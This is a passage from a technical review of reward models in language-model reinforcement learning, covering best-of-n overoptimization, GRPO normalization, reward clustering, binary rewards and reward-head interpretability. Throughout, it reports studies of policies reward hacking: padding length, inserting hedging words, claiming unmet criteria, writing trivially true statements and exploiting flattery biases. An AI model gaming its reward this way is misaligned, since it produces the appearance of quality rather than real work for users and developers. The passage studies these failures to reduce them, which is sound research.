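As $n$ grows, the weight $n u^{n-1}$ concentrates near $u = 1$. With 64 responses, the selected response comes from the top 1% of scores nearly half the time. Best-of-$n$ can get worse with more responses only if true quality falls somewhere as the score rises. A reward model can be accurate on nearly all comparisons and still have such a drop in its top 1%.

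The effect of best-of-$n$ sampling also depends on how the reward model's errors are distributed. If true quality is bounded and the errors are independent of it, quality keeps improving with $n$ when the errors are normal, but eventually falls back to the average of a random response when their tails are heavy enough. Squashing the scores into a bounded range afterwards doesn't prevent this, although a bounded reward does prevent the corresponding failure in training with a KL penalty. Normal errors can also be harmful if they are larger for bad responses. In simulations with such errors, best-of-$n$ sometimes did worse than picking a response at random.

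Gui and colleagues tested learned reward models on public sets of 32 responses per prompt and found that failures were rare and all involved writing code. In a separate test with 256 answers to each maths problem, one reward model was given the answers without the questions. Accuracy peaked at $n = 4$ and was 6 percentage points lower at $n = 256$. Accuracy did not clearly decline when the questions were included.

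A categorical head could still help best-of-$n$ if training it produced a better ranking, since its scores aren't just a scalar model's scores compressed into a fixed range. That benefit would come from what the network learned, not from the range of the bins.

### The missing comparison of reward heads

No published study appears to have compared categorical and scalar reward heads in Gao and colleagues' experimental setup, using the same network and comparisons for both. The closest studies change other variables or measure other outcomes.

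*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) compared three reward heads on the same base network and training data. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 62.3 for ArmoRM's scalar outputs, 64.1 for a quantile head and 66.2 for a diffusion head, which generates samples of possible scores. This is good evidence that the head can affect accuracy, but accuracy on fixed responses doesn't show how reliable a reward model remains when a policy is optimized against it.

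*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) tested three reward models under optimization, using best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 405 responses and a separate gold model to score the selected responses. The responses selected by the plain Bradley-Terry model had the highest proxy scores but the lowest gold scores. The model that did best doesn't use a categorical head, so the result shows only that changing the reward model can affect overoptimization.

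A useful test would use PPO to compare a categorical reward model with an ordinary scalar model and a scalar model whose output is squashed into a bounded range. If the categorical model beat only the ordinary scalar model, its bounded range might explain the advantage. If it also beat the squashed model, the cause would more likely be the way it was trained.

### How group normalization undoes saturation

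Near the top of its range, a bounded reward should give a policy little reason to improve its score further. GRPO can remove this protection because it usually divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

Suppose four responses to a prompt score 8.90, 8.91, 8.92 and 8.93 on a nine-point scale. Their mean is 8.915 and their standard deviation is 0.0112, so the normalized advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8 give the same advantages. Differences that may be noise therefore affect the policy as strongly as differences between poor and excellent responses.

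Squashing still changes the relative spacing of the scores. The logistic function maps scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8 to 0.881, 0.982, 0.998 and 0.9997, which gives advantages of −1.72, +0.35, +0.66 and +0.71. The two best responses therefore have almost the same advantage. But when all the responses have similar scores, the logistic function is nearly linear over their range, and dividing by the standard deviation restores almost the original advantages.

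Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, shows how much damage this can do. Language model agents earned 10 for completing a simulated household task, plus a small bonus for predicting what they would observe next. Over a whole attempt, the bonus could change the total by at most 0.1. When every attempt in a group failed, the rewards differed mainly in the bonus. If the bonus is a coefficient $c$ times a prediction score $s_i$, the advantage is

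$$\frac{c\,s_i - c\,\bar{s}}{c\,\operatorname{std}(s)} = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\operatorname{std}(s)}$$

Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the bonus's coefficient. Cutting the coefficient from 0.1 to 0.01 left the advantages about as large, and the agents' success rate still fell to 1% or less, even though they had learned to predict their observations almost perfectly. Removing only this division restored performance to the level of agents trained without the bonus. The bonus came from a rule rather than a learned reward model, but the same algebra applies to both.

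The same effect can give one person's opinion too much weight. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trained recommenders with a reward equal to the share of 40 people who had named an item. When only one response in a group earned any reward, a single vote gave it the same advantage as 40 votes would have. One run diverged, but another with a different model and a length control trained normally, so this is a worst case.

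*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that dropping the division improved both the quality and the variety of responses when a Bradley-Terry style model supplied the reward, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and reliable. The grouped rewards of Viswanathan and colleagues avoid the problem only when all the responses fall into one level, because the division then has no differences in reward to magnify.

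### A better critic and a flawed reward

Subtracting a baseline, unlike dividing by the standard deviation, doesn't change what the policy is trained to maximize, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) points out. This limits what a categorical critic can do about reward hacking. If the baseline $b(s)$ depends only on the text so far, $s$, its average effect on the policy's gradient over the possible next tokens $a$ is

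$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\, b(s) = b(s)\, \nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = 0$$

The sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1.

Suppose a flawed reward model gives a bloated answer 9 and a good one 6. If the critic predicts 7, the advantages are +2 and −1, and if it predicts 5, they are +4 and +1. The bloated answer's advantage is 3 higher in both cases. A more accurate critic reduces the noise in the updates, so it may help the policy reach the bloated answer faster. The better results in *Start Classifying* don't address this problem, because the training reward there didn't come from a learned model.

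The argument changes when the advantages are bootstrapped from the critic's later predictions. PPO often uses generalized advantage estimation, which blends those predictions with the final reward. If there are $n$ more tokens after the current one, no discounting and no KL penalty, the advantage is

$$A_t = \lambda^n r + (1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{n} \lambda^{l-1} V(s_{t+l}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $r$ is the final reward, $V$ is the critic's prediction, and $\lambda$ sets the blend of the two. At $\lambda = 1$ the later predictions drop out, and the critic serves only as a baseline. Below 1 the later predictions remain, and they depend on which token the policy chose, so errors in them can change what the policy learns.

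Fu and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.95$. For a token 100 places before the end, the final reward has a weight of only 0.6%, and the critic's later predictions make up the other 99.4%. This makes it plausible that an unstable critic caused much of the collapse with raw scores.

In this setting, a categorical critic's bounds could also restrain the policy. If the critic's range stopped at 5 while the reward model scored some answers at 50, early tokens would get little extra credit for rewards above 5, though the last few tokens would still get it. The bound would reduce the credit for real improvements above 5 in the same way.

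## Grouping scores into levels to reduce reward hacking

A bounded scale can still give equally good responses different scores. Grouping addresses this by giving responses with similar scores the same reward. Viswanathan and colleagues have studied this most thoroughly, and they begin with the Wimbledon question mentioned earlier.

They scored eight answers to "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", six of them correct. The table lists seven of the eight, in order of Skywork V1 score.

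| Answer | Wimbledon 2019 title | Skywork V1 | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Men's singles | −1.3 | 0.084 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Women's doubles | −1.7 | 0.048 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Women's doubles | −8.2 | 0.042 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Men's doubles | −15.4 | 0.031 |
| Jack Sock | None | −18.8 | 0.035 |
| Robert Farah | Men's doubles | −19.3 | 0.032 |
| Martina Hingis | None | −21.9 | 0.031 |

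The eighth answer, Simona Halep, won the women's singles and scored 0.074 with ArmoRM.

All the winners are equally good answers, but their Skywork scores span 18 points, and Farah scored below Sock, who won nothing. Always answering "Djokovic" would be harmless, but training could also teach the policy whatever feature causes such gaps, such as a writing style, and the policy could then take that feature to extremes.

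### Discriminative ability and specificity

Discriminative ability is the probability that a better response gets a higher score than a worse one. Specificity is the probability that two equally good responses get the same score, and oversensitivity is one minus specificity. Continuous scores are almost never exactly equal, so both definitions include a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and treat smaller gaps as ties. If $r$ is the score and $u$ the true quality,

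$$D(\varepsilon) = P\bigl(r(a) > r(b) + \varepsilon \mid u(a) > u(b)\bigr)$$

$$S(\varepsilon) = P\bigl(\lvert r(a) - r(b)\rvert \le \varepsilon \mid u(a) = u(b)\bigr)$$

The eight answers form 12 pairs with one correct and one wrong answer. With ArmoRM and a tolerance of 0.008, the correct answer wins in 7 of them, so discriminative ability is 58%. The answers also form 16 pairs of equally good answers, 15 with both correct and one with both wrong. ArmoRM's scores tie in 3 of these, so specificity is 19%. Skywork V1, with a tolerance of 3, has a discriminative ability of 83% and a specificity of 25%.

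Most reward model benchmarks measure only discriminative ability. RewardBench 2 has a "ties" subset with several correct answers per question, but this subset contributes only a sixteenth of the average score.

### What a threshold achieves in theory

Suppose a response is either wrong, with true quality 0, or right, with true quality 1. The reward model's score is the true quality plus an error drawn uniformly from −0.5 to 0.5. Wrong responses then score between −0.5 and 0.5 and right ones between 0.5 and 1.5, so the ranking is perfect. But two right responses almost never get the same score, so specificity at zero tolerance is zero.

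Raising the tolerance improves specificity at the expense of discriminative ability. The difference between two independent errors has a triangular distribution from −1 to 1, and it exceeds any $x$ between 0 and 1 with probability $(1-x)^2/2$. A right response fails to win by more than $\varepsilon$ only if the wrong response's error is higher by at least $1-\varepsilon$, which has probability $\varepsilon^2/2$. Two equally good responses differ by more than $\varepsilon$, in either direction, with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^2$. Therefore

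$$D(\varepsilon) = 1 - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}, \qquad S(\varepsilon) = 1-(1-\varepsilon)^2 = \varepsilon(2-\varepsilon)$$

$$\frac{D(\varepsilon)+S(\varepsilon)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \varepsilon - \frac{3}{4}\varepsilon^2$$

The average of discriminative ability and specificity peaks at 5/6 when $\varepsilon = 2/3$, where discriminative ability is 7/9 and specificity is 8/9. A threshold at 0.5 raises the average to 1, because it changes the score of every right response to 1 and every wrong response to 0, which makes both measures perfect.

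This result depends on three assumptions. The first is that true quality has only a few levels. Viswanathan and colleagues argue that people can perceive only a limited number of differences between responses, which is plausible for factual questions but less so for essays. If quality varied continuously, no two responses would be equally good, and any threshold would discard some real differences.

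The result also requires errors smaller than half the gap between levels. The Wimbledon scores don't meet this condition, because no threshold can put Farah above Sock.

Finally, grouping requires knowing where to put the threshold. With a threshold at 0.75 in the example, a quarter of the right responses would fall into the lower group. Discriminative ability would drop to 0.75, and specificity for pairs of right responses would drop to 0.625. If the equally good pairs are split evenly between pairs of right responses and pairs of wrong ones, the average of discriminative ability and specificity is 0.78, below the 5/6 that the raw scores reach at their best tolerance. The threshold must be within about 0.18 of its ideal position to beat the raw scores.

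With normally distributed errors, even the ideal threshold fails to separate some pairs that the raw scores rank correctly. If the standard deviation is half the gap between levels, the raw scores rank 92% of right-wrong pairs correctly, while a midpoint threshold separates only 71%. But specificity rises from zero to 73%. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that the midpoint threshold has a higher average of the two measures than the raw scores do at any tolerance smaller than the gap. When the standard deviation is about 0.83 of the gap, however, the advantage over the raw scores at their best tolerance is only about 0.01.

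The average is also a questionable measure of a reward's usefulness. A reward model that gave every response the same score would have a discriminative ability of 0 and a specificity of 1, for an average of 0.5. Perfectly ranked raw scores have the same average at zero tolerance, yet a policy could learn nothing from the constant scores.

Treating the errors as random is also a simplification, since a reward model's error is a fixed function of the text and a policy can learn to produce text with a larger error. A bound that holds for the starting model's responses may therefore fail for those the policy produces during training.

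### Reward clustering

In practice nobody knows the thresholds, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate the groups separately for each batch of responses to a prompt. They call the method reward clustering.

It scores each response, then runs the reward model four more times with 2% of its units randomly switched off. The spread of these four scores gives a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for response $i$. If scores vary normally, the probability that responses $i$ and $j$ are within a margin $\Delta$ of each other is

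$$P_{ij} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta - d}{s}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{-\Delta - d}{s}\right), \qquad d = r_i - r_j, \quad s = \sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}$$

The algorithm starts with each response in its own group and repeatedly merges the most similar groups. It allows a merge only if every pair in the new group has a probability above a cutoff $p^*$, a rule called complete linkage. The lowest group gets a reward of 0, the next gets 1, and so on.

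Suppose four responses score 6.0, 5.5, 4.9 and 2.0, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. Let the margin be 1 and the cutoff 0.8.

| Pair | Score gap | Probability of being within 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| B and C | 0.6 | 0.83 |
| A and C | 1.1 | 0.41 |
| C and D | 2.9 | 0.00 |

A and B merge first. C is close enough to B to join the group but too far from A, so it stays separate, and the rewards are 2, 2, 1 and 0. Grouping removes the difference between A and B but enlarges the difference between B and C, which was almost the same size. With GRPO's usual normalization, the gap between B's and C's advantages grows from 0.39 with raw scores to 1.21 with grouped ones, and C's advantage changes from +0.19 to −0.30. If the difference between B and C is noise, grouping roughly triples its influence.

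For any cutoff above 0.5, more dropout variance can only prevent merges. This is odd, because greater uncertainty about which response is better gives more reason to treat the two as equal. For example, if two responses have identical scores, each with a standard deviation of 1, the probability that the scores are within 1 of each other is only 0.52, so the algorithm keeps the responses apart.

This may be why the number of dropout passes hardly matters. With Skywork V1, the average of discriminative ability and specificity stayed between 70.7% and 70.9% with 3 to 12 passes. Training took about 15% longer with the extra passes. Viswanathan and colleagues did not test grouping by score gap alone, which would avoid those passes.

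They chose the margin and cutoff for each reward model using 13 handwritten prompts. For Skywork V1, the margin was 10 and the cutoff 0.8. If dropout variance is small, these settings divide the seven Skywork scores in the Wimbledon table into two groups. Djokovic, Strýcová and Hsieh get the higher reward, while Cabal and Farah get the same lower reward as the two wrong answers. ArmoRM's margin was 0.08, wider than the range of its eight Wimbledon scores, so all eight answers would probably get the same reward.

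### Tests on questions with several correct answers

The researchers tested reward clustering on the ties subset of RewardBench 2, with a tolerance of 10% of each prompt's score range. The table compares raw and clustered scores, in percent. The last column is the benchmark's own accuracy measure, which requires every correct answer to outscore every wrong one.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average | Standard accuracy |
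|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 → 97.4 | 42.4 → 52.5 | 70.8 → 74.9 | 99.0 → 74.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 → 96.0 | 45.2 → 50.4 | 71.7 → 73.2 | 88.2 → 67.7 |
| GRM | 97.0 → 82.6 | 41.4 → 78.5 | 69.2 → 80.6 | 83.3 → 35.3 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 → 85.4 | 35.4 → 56.0 | 64.4 → 70.7 | 68.6 → 36.3 |

Clustering improved the average of the two new measures for all four models, but sharply reduced standard accuracy. Standard accuracy is strict, since with 5 correct answers and 10 wrong ones, a single tie among the 50 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer makes the whole prompt count as a failure. But such a tie also matters in training, because it gives the policy no incentive to prefer that correct answer to that wrong one. For GRM, such ties occur on about two thirds of the prompts.

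RewardBench 2 combines accuracy with a measure of whether the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. Clustering lowered this combined score for every model, for example from 80.2 to 69.8 for Skywork V1 and from 67.7 to 45.1 for GRM.

The size of the improvement for Skywork V1 is also uncertain. The main results give an average of 74.9, but the paper's test of different numbers of dropout passes gives 70.9 for the default four passes, practically the same as the raw model's 70.8. The paper doesn't explain why this differs from the main result.

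Splitting each prompt's scores at the median, a simpler form of grouping, did worse than using the raw scores on the average measure for all four models. Its discriminative ability was only 66% to 68%. This fits the theory, since the median is the right threshold only when about half the answers are correct.

### A planted preference for hedging

To test whether grouping scores into levels reduces reward hacking, the researchers planted a known flaw in a reward model. They collected responses to prompts with instructions that a program could check, and sorted the responses by whether they followed the instructions and whether they used hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe".

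In most of the training comparisons, the preferred response was correct and the rejected one was incorrect but written in the same style. In the rest, both responses were equally correct, and the hedged one was preferred to the confident one. This second kind made up 10% of the comparisons for one reward model and 20% for the other. Both were Bradley-Terry models built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

When 20% of the comparisons were hedging comparisons, policies trained on the raw scores got better at following instructions at first, then got worse as they filled their responses with hedging words. Clustering the scores reduced the hedging and kept most of the gains in correctness. On one riddle, the raw-reward policy began by suggesting a casino and ended up inserting "possibly" into nearly every sentence. The clustered-reward policy also hedged a little, but it settled on one sensible answer.

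With 10% hedging comparisons, the raw reward still lowered correctness, but less sharply. Clipping the most extreme scores worked well at 10% but failed badly at 20%.

This is the paper's strongest evidence for grouping, because the researchers knew the flaw in advance and could check correctness without a second reward model. But the flaw was well suited to grouping, since the hedging comparisons were always between equally correct responses. Human raters, however, sometimes prefer a polished wrong answer to a plain correct one, and a reward model that learned this preference could put the wrong answer in a higher group.

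### Training with existing reward models

In the final experiment, the researchers used the same four reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO. Half of the 60,000 prompts came from instruction-following and maths datasets, and the other half from ordinary chatbot conversations. The researchers used two KL coefficients, trained each combination three times, and tested the policies on instruction following (IFEval), grade-school maths (GSM8K) and competition maths (MATH). This gave 24 comparisons between raw and clustered rewards.

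They count 10 improvements, no regressions and 14 results with no clear change. They treat results as different only if their one-standard-deviation ranges don't overlap, and the MATH results show how much the count depends on this criterion. The starting model scored 47.2 on MATH.

| Reward model | KL coefficient 0.01 | KL coefficient 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 ± 1.3 → 49.6 ± 0.5 | 51.9 ± 0.3 → 52.6 ± 0.4 |
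| Skywork V2 | 50.1 ± 1.6 → 47.8 ± 1.5 | 51.6 ± 0.8 → 33.4 ± 28.3 |
| GRM | 39.5 ± 0.9 → 45.9 ± 1.4 | 48.5 ± 0.3 → 49.0 ± 0.5 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 ± 27.0 → 38.0 ± 2.3 | 20.8 ± 16.8 → 45.1 ± 1.5 |

A gain of 0.7 points with Skywork V1 counts as an improvement, while a drop of 18.2 points with Skywork V2 counts as no change because the spread across runs is very large. The figures for that drop are consistent with two runs scoring near 50 and one near zero. In the failed run, the policy answered the worked examples in the test prompt instead of the question. Raw-reward runs sometimes failed in the same way, so clustering may not have caused the failure.

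Clustering helped most with GRM and ArmoRM, whose raw rewards had left the policy worse than the starting model or made it collapse. With the two Skywork models, it helped little or not at all on MATH. Four of the eight clustered results were below the starting model's score. Clustering seems to have limited the damage from unreliable rewards more than it helped the policy learn from good ones.

All the evidence comes from one base model and one training algorithm, GRPO. GRPO's normalization magnifies small score differences, so grouping might help less with an algorithm without this effect.

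### Binary and continuous versions of the same reward

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) provide an independent test in *Echo-N1*, where they trained a chatbot for emotional companionship. One of their reward models was WorldPM, a 72-billion-parameter scalar model they fine-tuned on comparisons of empathetic responses. It was 98% accurate on held-out comparisons, but the policy soon learned to write maximum-length responses. The preferred responses in WorldPM's training data were usually longer, and WorldPM had learned to reward length itself.

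The researchers then used WorldPM to estimate the probability that the policy's response was better than a good reference answer. Using this probability as the reward delayed the hacking from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000. Converting the probability into a binary reward, based on whether the response was better or worse than the reference, delayed the hacking compared with the continuous version. Zhang and colleagues show this only as training curves, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

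Padding a response raises a binary reward only if it moves the probability of beating the reference across the threshold. Suppose padding raises that probability from 0.6 to 0.9. The continuous reward rises by 0.3, but the binary reward stays at 1. If padding instead raises the probability from 0.45 to 0.55, the continuous reward rises by 0.1 and the binary reward rises from 0 to 1. This could explain a delay in reward hacking, but it gives no reason to expect a binary reward to prevent hacking when the reward model overrates length.

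The reference answer also provides a separate threshold for each prompt, which suits Bradley-Terry scores because their zero point can shift between prompts.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai et al., 2025) compared a binary reward for factual accuracy with a continuous one. The binary reward was 1 if a language model found no contradiction between the response and documents retrieved from the web, and 0 otherwise. The continuous reward, VeriScore, was based on the share of the response's claims that the documents supported.

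On long answers from Qwen3-8B, the share of incorrect claims fell from 61.9% to 37.5% with the binary reward and to 40.6% with VeriScore. The two rewards differed more in their effect on general chat quality, where the AlpacaEval score fell from 54.7 to 53.9 with the binary reward but to 42.2 with VeriScore. Policies trained with VeriScore had learned to add irrelevant facts or make broad statements that were trivially true. The binary reward shortened biographies from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, going from 8.8 to 8.6.

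This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of levels, because the two rewards check different things. Chen and colleagues ran two further tests that come closer. When the same language model rated factual accuracy from 0 to 10, the policy exploited that model's bias toward certain styles, which supports the binary version. But when they made VeriScore binary with a cutoff of 0.5, chat quality still declined. Grouping the scores did not remove the loophole, because a response consisting of obvious truths would easily pass the cutoff.

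Policies could also exploit the binary accuracy reward. With a KL coefficient of 0.001, one policy learned to write very short answers that made few claims that could be contradicted. Raising the coefficient to 0.003 prevented this.

### Errors large enough to cross a threshold

Real reward models often give good and bad responses scores that overlap too much for any single threshold to separate them. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tried four thresholds for AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for maths, on 750 answers to problems whose solutions are hard for a program to check.

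| Cutoff | Correct answers above it | Wrong answers above it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% |
| 3 | 84.2% | 33.5% |
| 5 | 73.8% | 23.9% |
| 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% |

Even the strictest cutoff accepted nearly a fifth of the wrong answers and rejected more than a third of the correct ones. In the theoretical example, the ideal cutoff accepted every correct answer and no wrong ones. Some of the overlap between the scores of correct and wrong answers may come from using one cutoff for all the problems, and these problems were unusually difficult to grade. But a policy trained with any of these cutoffs would get full reward for many wrong answers.

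Systematic errors can also push a score across a threshold. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five strong reward models and found persistent biases related to length, sycophancy and overconfidence, and preferences for the styles of particular language models. If flattery adds more to a score than the distance between two levels, grouping can still put a flattering bad response above a blunt good one.

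Coarse scores from language model judges have similar problems. *OPD Before RL* (2026) studied training with written grading criteria and found that a policy increasingly produced claims that its responses met the criteria, even when the required explanation was missing. The judge could still give these responses high scores. It also often gave full credit to every response to a prompt, so the scores did not distinguish between them.

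Fixing such errors requires new information about what the reward model gets wrong. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) have a language model read the policy's responses during training and write penalties for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to encourage. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone kept raising the reward score but eventually lowered results on outside benchmarks. The penalties allowed longer training and improved those results. They still helped after the researchers retrained the reward model on the discovered habits.

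### Lost signal when every response ties

If all the responses to a prompt fall into the same level, each reward equals the average and GRPO learns nothing from them. With eight attempts and a 5% chance of success on each, all eight fail about 66% of the time. A binary reward then doesn't reflect any progress the policy has made towards a solution. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that grouping may slow learning for this reason.

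*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, describes a binary reward as two plateaus with a cliff between them. A continuous reward adds a slope, which helps only if climbing it leads to better responses. In one example, a search agent earned a continuous reward for the overlap between its answer and the correct one. This restored the differences in reward between attempts, but the agent began making excessive tool calls and its training collapsed. The guide considers binary rewards adequate when the task is truly pass or fail and some attempts already succeed.

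Tao and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for keeping score differences within groups. Their method, HERO, uses a program to divide maths answers into correct and incorrect, then uses AceMath-7B-RM to rank the answers within each group. If rewards can vary by up to 0.05 around each level, incorrect answers get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05 and correct ones between 0.95 and 1.05. The reward model therefore can't rank an answer the program marked incorrect above one it marked correct.

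Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on 2,000 problems with answers that a program could check easily. Its average accuracy on four benchmarks was 58.3% after training with the binary reward, 56.4% with the reward model alone and 62.0% with HERO. HERO also gives more weight to prompts with a wide spread of scores, but without that feature it still reached 60.8%. On two benchmarks with answers that are hard to check, accuracy was 57.1% with the binary reward and 66.3% with HERO.

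Grading the incorrect answers helped more than grading the correct ones. Some incorrect solutions are closer to being right than others, so treating them as equal discards useful information. The checking program also rejected almost a third of the correct answers among the 750 hard-to-check ones, though it accepted no wrong ones. The reward model's scores can give those rejected correct answers some credit.

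The program's mistakes probably explain why a binary reward did so badly when the training problems were hard to check. The policy trained with it scored 47.4% on the four easily checked benchmarks, slightly below its 48.2% before reinforcement learning. Training with the reward model alone raised accuracy to 55.1%, despite that model's noisier judgements, and HERO raised it to 56.8%.

Reward clustering removes small score differences while HERO keeps them, and each approach suits the setting where it was tested. In the hedging experiment, differences between equally correct responses reflected a planted flaw, so removing them helped. In maths, differences between answers marked incorrect reflected progress and helped identify correct answers that the program had missed. A developer who doesn't know which kind of difference a reward model has learned could collect several responses that people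 consider equally good and check which features predict their scores. If length or hedging predicts them, grouping may help, as long as the effect is smaller than the gap between levels.

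## Reading the effect of an intervention from the output

A feature such as length can predict a reward model's scores without causing them, because longer answers may also be more thorough. To find out whether length itself matters, a researcher has to intervene, for example by padding an answer and scoring it again. Researchers can also intervene on activations, the numbers a network computes while producing the score. Either way, they compare the output before and after, so the kind of output limits which effects they can detect.

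No published study appears to have applied the same intervention to a scalar head and a categorical head on the same network. *Diffusion Reward Models* comes closest, with an example in which three reward models each scored the same response 100 times. ArmoRM gave the same score every time, while the diffusion head's scores fell into several separate clusters. The example did not test a changed version of the response. This section therefore compares the two heads using their formulas rather than experimental results.

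### Adding up a scalar score

A language model builds its last hidden vector by addition. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block adds a vector to the running total. The scalar head takes a weighted sum of the result, so the score splits into one term per block:

$$r = \mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{h}_0 + \sum_{\ell}\left(\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{a}_\ell + \mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{m}_\ell\right) + b$$

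Here $\mathbf{h}_0$ is the starting vector, and $\mathbf{a}_\ell$ and $\mathbf{m}_\ell$ are what the attention and feed-forward blocks of layer $\ell$ add. Most models rescale the total just before the head, so the split is exact only if we hold that rescaling fixed. Adding a vector $\mathbf{v}$ to the last hidden vector changes the score by $\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{v}$, regardless of the response or its original score.

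*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library built around this equation and applies it to ArmoRM and a Skywork reward model, using about 695 pairs from RewardBench. In both models, the last feed-forward block was among the ten largest contributors to the score gap in at least 96% of the pairs in each category. In Skywork, the gap did not reach half its final size until about 90% of the way through the layers.

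Nadaf also measured how the score changes with the concept of "agreement". The library takes the average difference between the hidden vectors of responses that agree and responses that don't, scales it to length 1, and adds multiples of it from −2 to 2. Skywork's score rose in a nearly straight line, by 1.002 per unit. Nadaf interprets this as a strong sign that the model represents agreement as a direction.

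The straight line is weak evidence because the library adds the vector at the final layer by default, where a random direction would also give a straight line. The slope also follows from the equation, and should be a constant times the cosine of the angle between the direction and $\mathbf{w}$. For Skywork's six concepts, the slope divided by the cosine is always between 2.82 and 2.95, so the experiment mostly measured the same constant six times. For ArmoRM, this ratio varies from 0.05 to 0.10, probably because the model combines 19 scores with weights that depend on the prompt. Adding the vector at an earlier layer would be a real test, because the remaining layers could make the response nonlinear.

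### Contributions that fail to predict effects

A block's contribution to the score is not the same as its causal effect. To measure causal effects, Nadaf used activation patching. The library ran the network on the preferred response, replaced one block's activations with those from the rejected response, and recorded how much the score changed. It did this for all 64 blocks of each model, on one pair from each of three categories.

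Blocks that contributed more to the gap did not generally have larger effects when swapped. The mean rank correlation between contribution and effect was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last feed-forward block contributed 5.60 to the gap, more than any other block, but swapping it had almost no effect. Swapping the first feed-forward block had an effect of 30.31.

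Nadaf argues that later blocks are redundant while everything depends on the early ones. That explanation is plausible for early blocks, but it can't explain the last block, because only the rescaling and the head come after it and nothing is left to compensate for a change in its output. Swapping that output at the final token, where the head computes the score, should have changed the score by roughly 5.6.

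The more likely cause is that the two responses differ in length. The library copies activations only at positions that both texts have. If the rejected response is shorter, the final token keeps its original activations, and swapping the last block has no effect. If the rejected response is longer, the final token receives activations from the middle of that response. The effect of 30.31 is also suspicious because the average gap for helpfulness pairs was only 6.4, and a swap that changes the score so much has probably disrupted the network. Given these problems and only one pair per category, the negative correlation is poor evidence about reward models, but the general warning against treating contributions as causes is sound.

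### A push on one logit

With a categorical head, an intervention at the last layer changes the logits, and the softmax turns these changes into a new expected score. Raising logit $\ell_i$ slightly raises $p_i$ and lowers every other probability in proportion:

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial \ell_i} = p_i(1-p_i), \qquad \frac{\partial p_j}{\partial \ell_i} = -p_i\,p_j \quad (j \ne i)$$

Multiplying each change by its bin's score and adding up gives

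$$\frac{\partial \hat{V}}{\partial \ell_i} = p_i z_i - p_i\sum_j p_j z_j = p_i\,(z_i - \hat{V})$$

The effect of a push on a bin is the bin's probability times its distance from the current expected score. For the five-bin head described earlier, with an expected score of 3.68, the rates are:

| Bin score | Probability | Distance from 3.68 | Change in score per unit of logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.028 | −2.68 | −0.075 |
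| 2 | 0.076 | −1.68 | −0.128 |
| 3 | 0.207 | −0.68 | −0.141 |
| 4 | 0.563 | +0.32 | +0.179 |
| 5 | 0.126 | +1.32 | +0.166 |

Bin 4 has more than four times the probability of bin 5, but a push on bin 4 changes the expected score barely more than an equal push on bin 5, because 4 is close to the expected score. If the expected score were exactly 4, a small push on bin 4 would not change the score.

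Adding a vector $\mathbf{v}$ to the hidden vector pushes every logit at once, bin $i$'s by $\mathbf{w}_i^\top\mathbf{v}$. For a small $\mathbf{v}$ the score changes by

$$\sum_i p_i\,(z_i - \hat{V})\,\mathbf{w}_i^\top\mathbf{v}$$

which is the covariance, under the predicted distribution, between the bins' scores and the pushes they receive. Suppose the intervention favours higher bins evenly, adding $c\,z_i$ to each logit. The change is then $c$ times the variance of the distribution. The five-bin distribution has a variance of 0.79. The version with tripled logits, which puts 0.94 on bin 4, has a variance of 0.066, so the same intervention moves its expected score only a twelfth as much. A researcher who looked only at expected scores might conclude that the concept hardly matters for the second response, when the network received exactly the same push.

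This saturation is easiest to see with two bins worth 0 and 1. Adding one unit to the top bin's logit raises the expected score from 0.50 to 0.73, but from 0.990 only to 0.996. The log-odds rise by exactly 1 in both cases. *Forbidden Facts* (Wang, Wang et al., 2023), a study of how Llama 2 avoids a word it has been told not to use, proves that adding $c$ to one logit adds $c$ to that outcome's log-odds, for any number of outcomes. In the paper's example, going from 99% to 99.9999% takes 9.2 extra units of logit, though the probability rises by less than one percentage point. The log-probability also saturates at that end of the range, changing by only 0.01.

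With Bradley-Terry scores, the edited response's score minus the original's is the log-odds that a rater would prefer the edited version, so no such conversion is needed.

### Four readouts of a changed distribution

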